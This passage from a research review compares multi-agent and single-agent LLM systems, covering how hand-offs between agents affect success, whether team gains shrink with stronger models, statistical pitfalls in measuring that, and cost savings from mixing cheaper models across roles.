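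Much of this result may come from a poor hand-off. The planning agent never saw the definitions of the database tools, so some of its orders named tools that didn't exist or gave inputs the tools didn't accept. Only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Showing it the definitions raised this share to 72 percent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with that correction.

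A much smaller experiment also suggests that hand-offs between agents matter. *Compositional Skill Execution in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, ICML 2026) reports 132 trials of eight configurations on a task with three dependent stages. When agents received the full history of the work instead of a shortened one, the teams' success rate rose from 50 to 100 percent. A team of mid-priced models needed as many rounds as one expensive model but five times as many tokens, and a badly chosen design used 55 times more tokens than the best baseline. A fixed sequence of roles worked best when the agents had full information at the start, and mutual review worked best when they had none. Each configuration had fewer than 17 trials on average, so the exact multiples matter less than the size of the hand-off effect.

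### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Gao, Li and colleagues reran three published comparisons with a newer model in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025). The last two columns below show the share of the single agent's errors that the multi-agent system removed, which adjusts for a better model leaving less to improve.

| Team and tasks | ChatGPT: single agent, then team (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: single agent, then team (%) | Errors removed, ChatGPT (%) | Errors removed, Gemini (%) |
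|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, short programs | 67.0, 87.7 | 90.2, 93.2 | 63 | 31 |
| Self-collaboration, short programs | 52.2, 68.2 | 79.6, 80.8 | 33 | 6 |
| Debate, school maths | 77, 85 | 93.8, 94.6 | 35 | 13 |

The teams' benefit fell even by this measure. Some of the decline may reflect who did the testing, because the older results come from the papers that introduced the systems. Across nine datasets, the teams used between 1.2 and 220 times as many input tokens as a single agent. The largest multiple was for AIME, a set of hard competition problems, which was also the exception where teams consistently did better. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest using a single agent for some requests and a team for others.

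Kim and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of the tasks. They calculate this threshold by dividing two estimated effects, 0.040 and 0.236. The first is so uncertain that its true value could be zero or negative, and the second is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the fact that many results come from the same six benchmarks.

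Some of their own results don't fit the rule. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 percent alone, just above the threshold, but reached 79 percent in a team with a coordinator. On command-line work, where the average single agent scored well below the threshold, using a team with a coordinator lowered the score from 34.4 to 27.8 percent. How well a task divides seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help than the single agent's score.

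Yang and Shi point out that luck in the single agent's score can distort such comparisons. Suppose a team and a single agent both succeed on 45 percent of tasks in the long run, and the team scores 45 in a test. If the single agent is lucky and scores 55, the team appears to lose 10 points, and if it is unlucky and scores 35, the team appears to gain 10. A plot of the team's gain against the single agent's score will then slope downwards, although the team's real effect is zero at every level.

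In a large sample, the measured slope approaches

λβ − (1 − λ)

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in the single agent's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. If β is zero and λ is 0.9, the measured slope is −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on different tasks from those on which they measured the team's gain. Their estimate of the slope was −0.41, with a 95 percent interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so their data can't settle whether the gain shrinks.

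There is even less evidence for combinatorial problems. CP-SynC's lead over an earlier system was much smaller with its strongest model than with weaker ones, which is consistent with gains shrinking as models improve. In the scheduling experiment, using a separate formulator and coder helped all three models, but none of the models could run the code it wrote. A useful test would give a current model CP-Agent's full environment and problems it doesn't already solve every time, then check whether adding a second agent helps.

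### Cheaper models for some roles

A team doesn't have to use the same model throughout. The following results also come from general tasks.

*Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) describes UniMASO, which searches for a good combination of prompt and model for each role. On five benchmarks, its mixed team averaged 70.40 percent, compared with 69.79 percent for a team with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every role, and cost 85.2 percent less to run. That saving excludes the cost of the search, which a user would recover only over many runs.

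The comparison with a single agent is more revealing. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent with an optimised prompt scored 68.25 percent at almost exactly the same running cost as the mixed team. The mixed team scored about two points higher, but the 85 percent saving does not apply to this comparison. The team also did worse on programming tasks, scoring 35.1 percent against the single agent's 38.9 percent, which matters to anyone who wants solver code.

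The strongest model isn't always the best choice for a role. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, tested 81 combinations of a planner and a solver (here a language model with search tools) on questions that require several facts. Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles got 31.71 percent right. Replacing the planner with the small and cheap Ministral 3 8B raised the score to 74.27 percent. As planner, Opus often answered from memory instead of planning, and the solver then never used its search tools. Better instructions might have prevented this, but the result shows that developers have to test the whole combination.

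In the same study, combinations with similar accuracy differed in cost by a factor of 13 to 32, depending on the benchmark. Testing every combination is expensive, so Hua and colleagues used a search method that runs the promising ones more often. It came close to the best accuracy with 62 to 76 percent fewer evaluations.

Mixing models can also lower accuracy. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used the stronger model throughout. A strong model helped more in the agents that did the work than in the coordinator.

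The scheduling experiment suggests that a developer using agents to write solver programs might start by choosing a better model for the formulator. The formulator used only 1.7 percent of the team's tokens, so even a model that cost ten times as much per token would raise the bill by only about 15 percent if input and output cost the same. The real increase would be larger, because most of the formulator's tokens are output, which usually costs more. A better formulator could help with the two largest warehouse problems, where the formulations often failed. GPT-5 had the highest rate of correct formulations in the two-agent workflow, 83.3 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most working programs and used the fewest tokens. Pairing GPT-5 as formulator with Gemini as coder would be an obvious trial, but Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues used one model for both roles in every run.
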